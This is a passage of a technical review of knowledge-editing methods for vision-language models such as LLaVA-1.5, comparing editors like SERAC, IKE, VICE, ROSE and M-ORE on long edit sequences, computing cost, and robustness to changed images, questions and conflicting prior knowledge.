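These are the reliability scores for visual semantic knowledge on LLaVA-1.5, in percent:

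| Further edits | FT-LLM, text | FT-LLM, image | FT-Alignment, image | SERAC, text | SERAC, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 27.8 | 41.1 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 46.7 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 41.5 | 45.1 | 29.8 | 27.9 | 29.9 |
| 40 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
| 80 | 33.7 | 38.3 | 27.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

As further edits are made, FT-LLM loses 15 points on text questions, two-fifths of them in the first three edits. The unedited model scores 27.8 on these questions, the same as FT-Alignment, so FT-LLM's gain over the unedited model shrinks from 21 points to 6.

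SERAC's text score is the same as the unedited model's from the start, so it has no improvement to lose, although Du and colleagues conclude that it keeps its edits well because of its explicit memory. FT-LLM gets worse over 80 further edits but still scores 6 points higher than SERAC on text questions and 10 points higher on questions with a picture.

SERAC's drop from 41.1 to 29.7 on picture questions may not be a real loss, because its score in the single-edit test was already 30.0.

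FT-Alignment drops to SERAC's level on picture questions within ten edits. Its image locality falls from 19.4 to 0.9, so nearly every answer token on unrelated pictures changes. FT-LLM's text locality also falls as edits accumulate, from 76.9 to 43.0.

Over ten further edits, FT-LLM's text reliability falls more on gestures (7.5 points) than on entities (2.4 points). On BLIP-2, the losses are 9.9 and 6.1 points. This may be because rules about referees and traffic police resemble each other, so their updates change the same weights in conflicting ways, but nobody has tested this explanation.

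### Facts about one to five users

For user-specific knowledge, Du and colleagues add the facts of whole users, with up to nine items each. These are again the reliability scores for LLaVA-1.5:

| Users added | FT-LLM, text | FT-LLM, image | SERAC, text | SERAC, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 37.3 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| 3 | 51.3 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 |

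The unedited model scores about 42 on the text questions, so FT-LLM keeps roughly half of its original gain. Most of the loss comes with the first added user. As before, SERAC is stable but does not improve scores on the text questions.

BLIP-2 does worse. With five users added, FT-LLM's image reliability falls from 27.6 to 14.2, about the same as SERAC's 14.4. FT-Alignment falls from 17.2 to 5.4, so the model is probably worse at these questions than before any editing.

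The test puts everyone's facts into one set of weights, whereas a text store can keep each user's facts separate.

### Why the sequence test leaves out IKE

Du and colleagues exclude IKE and KE because "the edit samples also need to serve as test samples", which they say is not feasible in this setting. They don't explain why, but the problem for IKE is probably that the standard test puts the edit being tested directly into the prompt. Eighty later edits would change neither the prompt nor the weights, so the score would stay the same. A meaningful test needs a memory of all the edits and a way to choose among them, both of which VICE adds to IKE.

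In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run IKE in sequences of up to 100 edits. On the captioning dataset E-IC, its reliability with LLaVA-1.5 is 94.1% after one edit and 78.8% after 100. This is weak evidence that IKE forgets, because the two scores may not be comparable. Several editors' one-edit scores on E-IC are exact multiples of one seventeenth, which is what a test on a single 17-token caption would produce. The score after 100 edits averages over many captions, some of which are presumably harder.

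### One thousand edits

The longest edit sequences use E-VQA, E-IC and VLKEB. Apart from the E-IC captions, these edits mostly have short answers, and none of the datasets targets gesture rules or facts about users.

Wang and colleagues compare VICE with other editors after 1,000 edits. *ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer editor on the same datasets. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5, with image generalization labeled "new image".

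| Editor | E-VQA, reliability | E-VQA, new image | E-VQA, image locality | E-IC, reliability | E-IC, new image | E-IC, image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 60.2 | 51.0 | 29.5 | 64.2 | 57.1 | 38.3 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 80.6 |
| SERAC | 85.6 | 82.0 | 15.7 | 52.9 | 49.0 | 16.7 |
| LiveEdit | 92.9 | 84.3 | 96.4 | 72.8 | 57.1 | 99.8 |
| ROSE | 97.6 | 77.8 | 95.5 | 90.7 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
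| VICE | 100.0 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 60.9 | 99.9 |

Both papers copied their figures for MEND, SERAC and LiveEdit from Chen and colleagues, so their agreement on those rows is not a replication. Li and colleagues ran the same three editors themselves for 100 edits. They confirmed that MEND collapses on E-VQA, where its reliability was 1.1%, compared with 2.2% in the copied results. But on E-IC they reported 0.1% for MEND, while the copied figure is 56.8%, so MEND's score on captions after many edits is uncertain.

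On E-VQA, SERAC's reliability is high and its image locality is low, again because its classifier accepts most questions. On VLKEB, its reliability falls from 89.8% with one edit to 60.9% with 1,000, as expected when a text classifier must choose among many similar questions.

VICE's reliability is the same after 1,000 edits as after one on all three datasets, but its score on captions with a new image falls from 79.6 after one edit to 77.9 after ten, 74.0 after 100 and 60.9 after 1,000. Wang and colleagues describe its performance as showing little degradation, which isn't true of these captions. With MiniGPT-4, the caption score after 1,000 edits is 57.3, below LiveEdit's 62.3.

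This drop must come from retrieving the wrong edit. Adding entries to the memory can't lower the similarity of the best match, so a question that passed VICE's threshold with one stored edit still passes with 1,000, but a different edit may now match best. Caption requests are worded much alike, so the retriever has to rely mainly on the picture. Questions about "the gesture in the image" are also worded alike, so a large memory of gestures may have the same problem.

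### Parameter editors built for long sequences

Li and colleagues looked at why MEND collapses. Across ten edits to BLIP-2, the early updates changed different weights, but later ones kept changing the same small group of weights, mostly in the same direction. As a result, each new edit overwrote part of the earlier ones.

M-ORE, the editor they propose, discourages this reuse. It writes the change to a weight matrix as a product,

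$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $A$ stays fixed and its rows are perpendicular directions, and only $B$ changes. After each edit, M-ORE records how strongly the edit's inputs used each direction, as a vector $z$. For the next edit, it multiplies the gradient $G$ by a matrix that shrinks the step in directions that earlier edits used heavily:

$$\Delta B = -\eta\, G\,(I + S)^{-1}, \qquad S = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{earlier edits}} z z^\top$$

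Suppose there are two directions and one earlier edit with $z = (3, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the step in the first direction shrinks to a tenth, and the step in the second is unchanged. The published setting for LLaVA-1.5 is $\lambda = 2{,}000$, so the squared values in $z$ have to add up to thousands before earlier edits make much difference.

M-ORE also keeps separate records for the language layers and the module that converts pictures for them. In Qwen3-VL, that module's average output is 51.5, compared with 10 to 26 in typical language layers, so a shared record would mostly reflect the pictures.

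These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 after 100 edits:

| Editor | E-VQA, reliability | E-VQA, image locality | E-IC, reliability | E-IC, image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 74.6 | 65.7 | 86.0 | 11.3 |
| IKE | 38.9 | 11.2 | 78.8 | 12.9 |
| SERAC | 87.7 | 20.8 | 73.4 | 25.9 |
| LiveEdit | 90.2 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 96.8 |
| M-ORE | 97.4 | 91.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 |

M-ORE has the highest reliability on both datasets, and it also works on newer models, with 91.9% on E-IC for Qwen3-VL. Its scores may be generous, though. If $M_t$ is the model after edit number $t$, the paper defines reliability as

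$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\left[M_t(i_t, q_t) = a_t\right].$$

This tests each edit immediately after M-ORE makes it. A high score shows that the hundredth edit works, but not that the first one still does. The locality formula compares the model only with its state one edit earlier, so slow drift over 100 edits would hardly lower the score. Du and colleagues' test is stricter because it goes back to the first edit.

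IKE scores 38.9% on E-VQA, although it leads elsewhere in single-edit tests. VICE, which is built on IKE, reaches 100% on the same model and dataset, so the difference may come from how the prompt presents the edit.

ROSE takes a more direct approach to protecting earlier edits. It keeps the original weight matrix and edits a copy of it. If $x$ is an input from an earlier edit, the copy gives the same output for $x$ as before as long as the new change satisfies

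$$\Delta W\, x = 0.$$

ROSE therefore removes the part of each gradient that points along earlier inputs. If an earlier input was $(1, 0)$ and a row of the proposed change is $(3, 2)$, ROSE changes the row to $(0, 2)$, which has no effect on that input.

At question time, ROSE compares the picture and the text with a stored vector for each edit. It uses the edited copy only if they are similar enough, and otherwise the original matrix. This makes ROSE partly a memory-based editor. Song and colleagues tested the parts separately with 1,000 edits on VLKEB:

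| Version | Reliability | New image | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.2 | 75.9 | 7.4 |
| ROSE without protection of earlier inputs | 78.7 | 71.1 | 85.5 |
| ROSE without the comparison with stored vectors | 92.0 | 89.0 | 26.0 |
| Full ROSE | 95.2 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes from protecting earlier inputs, and most of the locality comes from the stored vectors. On this evidence, a parameter editor can retain 1,000 short edits but still needs a memory like SERAC's to avoid changing other answers.

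The protection is also limited because each edit can use up two directions, one for the text and one for the picture. The matrix that ROSE edits in LLaVA-1.5 takes inputs with 11,008 dimensions, so unused directions could run out after about 5,500 edits. Song and colleagues suggest dropping the less important directions at that point, though this would lose some old knowledge.

### Thousands of updates at once

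*MMKU-Bench* has about 13,500 updates to things the models already answered correctly and 12,300 additions of things they mostly didn't know. Like the sequences above, it mainly uses short answers. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. These are the results for InternVL2.5, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Updates, new answer | Updates, old answer | Additions, correct |
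|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Right text in the prompt | 67.0 | 6.5 | 76.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 35.2 | 5.5 | 17.4 |
| LoRA | 29.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| GRACE | 0.6 | 30.2 | 0.3 |
| WISE | 6.1 | 39.5 | 6.5 |

GRACE and WISE almost completely fail. Most of their answers to update questions are neither the new answer nor the old one. If these editors had never found a match, the old answers would have stayed in place, so they probably often applied the wrong edit. The results for Qwen2.5-VL are similar.

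Supplying the right text works much better, although this condition leaves out retrieval errors. It beats full fine-tuning by 32 points on updates and 59 on additions. The same pattern appeared in the single-edit tests, where IKE's lead on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 was largest on user facts, which are also additions. Prompt text that contradicts an old answer has to compete with what the model has already learned, while fine-tuning seems to benefit from existing knowledge of the subject. Topic confounds the comparison between updates and additions, because the updates are mostly about plants and birds and the additions mostly about celebrities.

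Fine-tuning also harmed general abilities more when it updated old knowledge than when it added new knowledge. On MME, a broad test of image understanding, InternVL2.5's score fell from 1,688 to 499 after full fine-tuning on the updates and to 1,091 after the additions. WISE kept the score above 1,670 but learned very little.

### The cost of making and storing an edit

Measured costs are scarce. Song and colleagues timed ROSE on LLaVA-1.5 with a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card:

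| Edits so far | Seconds per edit | Seconds per question | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 16,782 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.18 | 16,827 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 16,858 |
| 1,000 | 1.31 | 1.13 | 17,006 |

Memory grows by about 0.22 MB per edit, and the time per question hardly changes after the first ten edits. Song and colleagues don't time the unedited model, so these figures don't show how much time ROSE adds per question.

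Li and colleagues plot M-ORE's time and memory over a sequence of edits. The first edit takes longer because of a one-off set-up, after which both time and memory stay flat. With their settings for LLaVA-1.5, the matrices $A$ and $B$ for the seven edited language layers contain about 54 million numbers in total, or 108 MB at two bytes each, regardless of the number of edits. By contrast, a memory-based editor's storage grows with every edit.

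Storing a fact as text takes far less space than storing changed weights. A 100-word fact is about 600 bytes. VICE's search vector has 256 numbers, which adds 1 KB at four bytes each, and a photograph of the object might add 100 KB. Giving each user a separate FT-LLM edit might mean saving a whole language layer of LLaVA-1.5 per user, which takes about 405 MB. A million users' layers would take up 405 terabytes, and the server would have to load the right layer for each user.

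Some editors, including SERAC and MEND, also need training before the first edit, which is worthwhile only if they make many edits afterwards. VICE's scope head has only about 1.3 million weights, and Wang and colleagues train it for 80 passes through each dataset's training split. After that, each new edit needs a written summary of the picture, up to 128 tokens long.

### The cost of each question

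A memory-based editor has to search its store for every question. According to Li and colleagues, comparing a question with every stored edit takes $O(t)$ computation, which grows in proportion to the number of edits $t$. An index that finds approximate matches can reduce this to about $O(\log t)$.

For assistants of ordinary size, even the full search takes little computation. Comparing one question with a million of VICE's vectors takes 256 million multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion to process a single token. Encoding the user's picture for the search probably takes more computation than the search itself. SERAC's slower classifier is an exception because it runs a network on every pair.

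The prompt is the larger overhead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that VICE shifts some of the computational burden of editing to memory, retrieval and longer prompts, but they don't report how many tokens or seconds this adds. Du and colleagues don't report these figures for IKE either.

The simplest way to shorten the prompt is to use fewer demonstrations. Copy demonstrations hardly mattered in IKE's tests on GPT-J, and a good scope classifier might make some of the retain demonstrations unnecessary by keeping edits away from unrelated questions. Removing every demonstration is riskier, as the tests of VICE showed.

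Another approach replaces words or photographs with vectors, as UniKE and in-context prompt tuning do. RECIPE turns each edit into a short learned prompt and retrieves it when a question matches. In results reprinted by Song and colleagues, RECIPE keeps 87.0% reliability on E-VQA after 1,000 edits but only 53.1% on E-IC, so a compressed edit can be much less reliable when the answer is a whole sentence, which is a concern for descriptions of gestures and users. Context distillation removes the prompt altogether.

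### When a weight edit becomes cheaper

Suppose a user tells an assistant a 100-word fact about a dog. At 1.3 tokens per word, the fact takes 130 tokens. Suppose also that IKE adds 32 demonstrations of 50 tokens each. Every question about the dog then carries

$$130 + 32 \times 50 = 1{,}730$$

extra tokens. Over 1,000 questions, this comes to 1.73 million tokens. The demonstrations have to be short. If each contained its own 100-word description, the 32 of them would take up more than the 4,096 tokens that LLaVA-1.5's language model can process at once.

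The extra delay is modest because a model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Processing 1,730 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 24 trillion operations. A graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations per second would take about a quarter of a second.

For comparison, take FT-LLM with the 40 steps that Du and colleagues use on LLaVA-1.5. Each step processes 576 tokens for the picture and 130 for the fact. Only the last layer changes, so a step costs little more than reading those tokens once. The whole edit costs about

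$$40 \times (576 + 130) = 28{,}240$$

tokens' worth of computation. Dividing this by the extra tokens per question gives the point at which the weight edit becomes cheaper:

$$\frac{28{,}240}{1{,}730} \approx 16.3$$

The weight edit is cheaper from the 17th question onwards. Changing more layers would roughly triple the cost of each step and delay that point until the 49th question.

Prompt caching changes the result considerably. A server can save the keys and values that the model computes for a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. Assume that a reused token costs a tenth as much as a new one, and that only the first question pays the full price:

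| Prompt contains | Extra tokens per question | Tokens over 1,000 questions | Weight edit cheaper from question | With caching, from question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and 32 demonstrations | 1,730 | 1,730,000 | 17 | 155 |
| Fact and 8 demonstrations | 530 | 530,000 | 54 | 524 |
| Fact only | 130 | 130,000 | 218 | 2,164 |

Only questions about the dog count toward the total, provided the assistant retrieves facts instead of putting all of them in every prompt. Someone who asks one such question a week would need more than four years to reach question 218.

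Caching LLaVA-1.5's keys and values takes about 0.5 MB per token, so the full 1,730-token prompt needs about 0.9 GB. With separate demonstrations for each of 1,000 facts, the cache would need about 900 GB. Using the same demonstrations for every fact would save nearly all of this memory, but they would probably work less well, as random demonstrations did on GPT-J. The new picture also has to come after the cached text, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it.

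The calculation compares only how much computing each method uses, and FT-LLM was much less accurate than IKE when LLaVA-1.5 answered text questions about user facts. Redoing a weight edit that other edits have damaged would add another 28,240 tokens each time.

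## Robustness tests with changed images, questions and contexts

An edit can pass the standard tests and still fail when something incidental changes, such as the scenery behind the referee, the way a question uses the rule, or the other text in the prompt. Image generalization tests for some of these failures with a second photograph. But a new photograph changes many things at once, so if the model answers wrongly, we can't tell which change caused it.

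### Changed backgrounds

Wang and colleagues, who developed VICE, built the WATERBIRD-EDIT test to isolate the effect of the background. The model has to classify birds in photographs from CUB-200-2011, a public collection of bird pictures, as land birds or water birds. The right answer depends only on the species, but a model might guess from the scenery.

They kept 500 photographs that the model had got wrong, and each became an edit supplying the correct habitat. After all 500 edits, they tested the model on a different photograph of each bird's species. A vision-language model labelled the backgrounds as land or water, which gives four groups of photographs. The performance gap is the overall accuracy $G$ minus the accuracy $G_g$ of the worst group:

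$$\text{gap} = G - \min_g G_g$$

| Editor | Overall | Water bird, water behind | Water bird, land behind | Land bird, water behind | Land bird, land behind | Gap | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 24.3 | 87.8 |
| LiveEdit | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 | 16.1 | 92.4 |
| VICE | 93.4 | 88.7 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 4.7 | 89.0 |

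LiveEdit does worst on land birds in front of water, as expected if water in the picture pushes the model towards the answer "water". Fine-tuning does worst on water birds in front of water, where the bird and the background agree, so the fine-tuned model can't simply be following the background. It seems to favour the answer "land", especially when there is water in the picture. The choice of edits may explain this. Each edit corrects a mistake, and if water had often misled the original model about land birds, many of the edits would have taught the model to answer "land" for a picture with water in it.

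The published averages imply that each group has roughly 100 to 160 photographs, so a group accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points. The lowest of four such scores will usually fall a few points below the average by chance. VICE's gap of 4.7 points could therefore arise by chance, without any background effect, but the other two gaps are too large for that.

Wang and colleagues also masked the background, leaving only the bird. Fine-tuning gained 2.6 points and LiveEdit gained 8.6, which confirms that the background had been hurting LiveEdit. VICE lost 4.4 points and ended up below LiveEdit. VICE's retrieval step may be responsible, because CLIP encodes the whole picture and a cut-out bird looks unlike any stored photograph.

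The test leaves out SERAC and plain IKE. VICE's small gap is weak evidence about prompting in general, because its prompts contain written summaries that separate the relevant visual evidence from distractions.

*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) argues that weight edits are fragile because they train on a single example and absorb its incidental details. The paper's remedy is to train on altered versions of that example. If $z$ is the vector for the picture and question, and $L$ is the loss for the new answer, the method looks for the small change that makes the new answer least likely:

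$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(z + \delta)$$

It finds several such changes from random starting points, then trains the edited layer to produce nearly the same output for all of them. These changes are shifts in the model's vectors rather than new photographs, so they may not correspond to real changes in a scene, such as a different stadium or different light.

WATERBIRD-EDIT shows that scenery can affect whether an edit works, but choosing between two bird labels is much simpler than interpreting a gesture. Guessing the bird label is right about half the time. Retrieving the wrong edit often does no harm, because all 500 edits share two answers, whereas the wrong gesture edit would usually supply the wrong rule. A mask can separate a bird from its surroundings, but a gesture is a position of the referee's body, so the kit and the camera angle remain after masking.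 The setting is also sometimes relevant to a gesture's meaning, since a raised arm can mean different things in soccer and basketball.

A user would find this kind of failure hard to notice. Someone who stored a league's new restart rule with a daylight photograph might get the old rule when asking about a night match. An assistant that recognises a dog on the living-room rug might fail to recognise it on a beach and leave out its fear of stairs.

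### Changed questions

Portability questions require the model to use the content of an edit rather than just state it, as reliability questions do. For gestures and user facts, Du and colleagues test portability by joining two similar pictures into one and asking about a detail in one half, such as the top worn by the referee who is signalling offside. The model has to find the right half and then identify the detail.

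No editor reaches 30% on these questions, and the edits are probably only part of the reason. A model that saw both tops correctly and picked a referee at random would be right about half the time when the colours differ. Scores this low suggest that the models also have trouble reading the detail, or that they word their answers differently from the reference. When the reference answer is one word, such as "black", token scoring gives no credit if the model would begin with "The". On BLIP-2, every editor scores below 7% for gestures, which is too low for a useful comparison.

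IKE's large lead in reliability disappears here, probably because the answer is no longer in the prompt. The new fact mentions the penalty spot, which doesn't help with the colour of a top, and the demonstrations are text about other edits. Some parameter editors may still do relatively well partly because, after a weight edit, the model receives only the picture and the question, with no irrelevant text to distract it. Another possible reason is that FT-Alignment, which scores highest for gestures on LLaVA-1.5, changes how the model processes pictures, which could help it find the edited signal.

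KE's lead on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 is harder to explain. MEND also trains a hypernetwork for the same three layers on the same data, but it scores six points below KE for gestures on MiniGPT-4 and about two below SERAC, which barely edits that model.

FT-Alignment's advantage is also short-lived. In the repeated-edit test on LLaVA-1.5, its portability for gestures falls from 15.0 to 6.5 after three further edits, while SERAC's stays at about 11. For user facts, FT-Alignment's portability falls from 21.1 to 6.6 once a second user's facts go into the weights.

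Prompting does much better when the follow-up question asks for another fact. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, edited who appears in a picture and then asked a question about that person. If the model now identifies a pictured footballer as Messi, for example, it should also name Messi's club. They tested 920 such edits on two older models:

| Editor | InstructBLIP, edited identity | InstructBLIP, follow-up fact | MiniGPT-v2, edited identity | MiniGPT-v2, follow-up fact |
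|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language model | 98.5 | 9.1 | 95.8 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 89.6 | 38.1 | 98.0 | 16.7 |
| MEND, language model | 88.6 | 9.5 | 26.5 | 4.5 |
| MEND, visual side | 32.4 | 18.4 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| SERAC | 98.5 | 9.1 | 95.8 | 8.7 |
| IKE | 68.3 | 49.1 | 47.6 | 60.6 |

IKE scores best on the follow-up facts, although it is less reliable on the edit itself. SERAC and language-model fine-tuning have identical scores in all four columns. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the two sets of scores may not be independent measurements.

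These results count against Du and colleagues' conclusion that parameter editors are better at applying new knowledge. Prompting seems to help when the new fact is a step towards the answer, such as Messi's name in a question about his club. It helps less when the rest of the task is visual.

An assistant helping a trainee referee might therefore state a stored restart rule correctly and still fail to identify which official in a photograph is giving the signal. Getting the rule right would be a poor reason to trust the assistant to identify the official.

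### Questions that need two edits

Some questions depend on more than one edit. *A³E* (Piao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a text-only example in which one edit adds fever as a symptom of COVID-19, another adds loss of taste, and answering a question about the disease's symptoms requires both.

*MemEIC* (Seong, Park and colleagues, 2025) combines a picture edit with a text edit. The first makes the model identify the man in a photograph as Donald Trump instead of Boris Johnson. The second updates Trump from 45th to 47th president. The test question is "What position did the person in the photo recently assume?" SERAC uses at most one edit per question, so it can't supply both facts.

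MemEIC stores edits both outside the model and in its weights. To answer the test question, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the question into a visual part, about who is in the photograph, and a text part, about that person's position.
2. MemEIC searches a memory of picture edits, giving equal weight to the similarity of the images and of the questions. It puts the name it finds into the text part, then searches a second memory of text edits.
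3. Both retrieved facts go into the prompt.
4. The model answers with two LoRA adapters switched on, one trained on the picture edits and the other on the text edits. A further set of trained weights, the connector, adjusts attention so that the model can combine the two. It is active only when a question needs both kinds of edit.

The connector is trained before the test edits, with both true and false retrieved facts, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on retrieval.

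In one experiment on LLaVA-1.5, Seong and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval. With both facts in the prompt and no adapters, the model answered 64.9% of the combined questions correctly. Adding the two adapters raised the score to 78.2%, but it fell to 63.4% when 100 other edits came between the edit and the test. With the connector, the score was 99.2% immediately after the edit and 97.0% after 100 other edits.

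Seong and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone can't integrate the facts, partly because the model's old knowledge conflicts with them. Training is another possible explanation, because the connector was trained on questions of this kind, while the plain model received just two questions and answers with no demonstrations. No version in this comparison was trained to use retrieved facts without also storing the edits in adapters, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from storing each edit twice.

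With real retrieval, MemEIC averaged 80.6% on combined questions, and the best baseline, a single LoRA adapter, averaged 62.1%. MemEIC scored 98.9% on questions about the picture edit alone and 92.5% on questions about the text edit alone. If errors on the two parts were independent, the model would get both right about 91.5% of the time, so combining the edits lowers accuracy by roughly another 11 points.

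A text-only hybrid gives a clearer picture of what each kind of storage contributes. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, combine retrieved text with one adapter for questions about an edit and another for unrelated questions. An answer counts as correct if the model finds it more probable than the competing one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets, with MQuAKE-CF containing questions that may need several facts:

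| Version | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 41.4 | 43.8 | 29.3 |
| Adapters only | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.8 |
| Retrieved text only | 78.6 | 84.1 | 92.3 |
| Both | 81.8 | 89.5 | 99.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the retrieved text. On CounterFact and ZsRE, the adapters mainly keep unrelated answers from changing. For example, they raise locality on ZsRE from 76% to 88%. Unlike MemEIC, this system doesn't rely on its adapters to store every edit.

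All these tests use facts about entities or text alone, but personal facts can create the same problem. A user might store a photograph of a dog called Bo and later mention that Bo now lives with the user's sister. To say where the dog in a new picture lives, the assistant must recognise Bo and then find the later fact. If it recognises Bo but misses the later fact, it could give the old address.

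### Conflicts with what the model already believes

A new fact in the prompt doesn't always override what a model learned in training. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, compared such conflicts for named and pictured entities. They gave models a written statement that contradicted a known fact about a celebrity, building or artwork. They then showed the model either the entity's name or a picture of it and asked about the fact. They kept only cases where the model recognised the entity and knew the original fact.

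The table shows how often each model kept to the original answer when asked who made an artwork, in percent:

| Model | Artwork named | Artwork pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.4 | 84.7 |

All the models except Gemma-3-27B kept the old answer much more often when given a picture instead of a name. The size of the effect also depends on the type of fact. For the country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B kept the old answer 2% of the time with a name and 83% with a picture. For celebrities' birth years, it did so 3% of the time in both cases.

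Paraselli and colleagues trace the difference to timing. Early feed-forward layers normally retrieve known facts about an entity. When the prompt names the entity, attention to the contradicting statement suppresses this retrieval. The model needs more layers to recognise the entity in a picture, so the suppression comes too late.

To test this, they stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the statement. When the entity was named, the models moved strongly towards the old answers, and restoring the original feed-forward outputs undid most of that shift. When the entity was shown in a picture, blocking attention made little difference, as expected if the statement had hardly been suppressing anything. Asking the models to reason step by step barely helped, but adding more visual information to the context reduced the bias towards old answers.

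*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) finds a similar division when a picture contradicts common knowledge. Attention pushes the model's answer towards the picture, feed-forward layers push it towards the learned belief, and a small set of attention heads in the upper layers determines which one the model follows.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked models about one or the other. Models often answered from the same source whichever one the question was about, but some favoured the image and others the caption. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) points out that this line of work doesn't explicitly control for conflicts with the model's own memory.

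The gesture edits by Du and colleagues show little sign of the same problem, since IKE is almost as reliable with pictures as with text questions on LLaVA-1.5. But IKE puts the new rule right before the question, so the model may not need to recognise the signal. An assistant that stores the rule under the word "offside" and then receives a photograph would be closer to the harder condition in the study by Paraselli and colleagues.

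For user facts, IKE's score falls by 13 points when the question comes with a picture. Conflicting knowledge from training is an unlikely cause, since a model wouldn't have learned whether Bo likes stairs. The risk is greater for users who rely on a local rule that differs from a well-known one. The assistant might give the local rule when asked about offside by name but revert to the official rule when shown a photograph of the signal.

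### Surplus demonstrations and distracting facts

Even correct text in a prompt can interfere with an edit, although the evidence comes from text-only models. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows that an edit can fail when the demonstrations include too many retain examples. With too few, the edit spreads to neighbouring facts, as in IKE's tests on GPT-J.

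These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B. A success again means that the right answer is more probable than the wrong one.

| How the system chooses demonstrations | Edited facts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| IKE, by similarity | 78.0 | 52.0 |
| Earlier trained retriever, rewarded for edit success | 85.0 | 34.7 |
| New retriever, also rewarded for rewordings and neighbouring facts | 92.0 | 57.7 |

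The earlier retriever learned to discard retain examples because they interfered with the edit. The new retriever improves on IKE in both columns, but the model still gets more than two in five neighbouring facts wrong. The paper attributes this to the limits of in-context learning.

An irrelevant stored fact can be just as disruptive when it is about the right subject. In the ZsRE test by Zhang and Huang, many unrelated questions were about a different fact on the same subject as an edit. Adding retrieved text without adapters lowered accuracy on these questions from 82% to 76%. In a separate test with deliberate distractors, a system that retrieved an edit whenever its subject appeared made the right choice 79% of the time, compared with about 99% for a trained classifier.

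Searching for stored facts by name would be risky for the same reason. A question about how the offside and corner-kick signals differ mentions offside but doesn't ask about the restart rule, and a question about Bo's diet has nothing to do with stairs. If an assistant added every stored fact about Bo to the prompt, an irrelevant one could affect the answer, and the user couldn't easily tell why.
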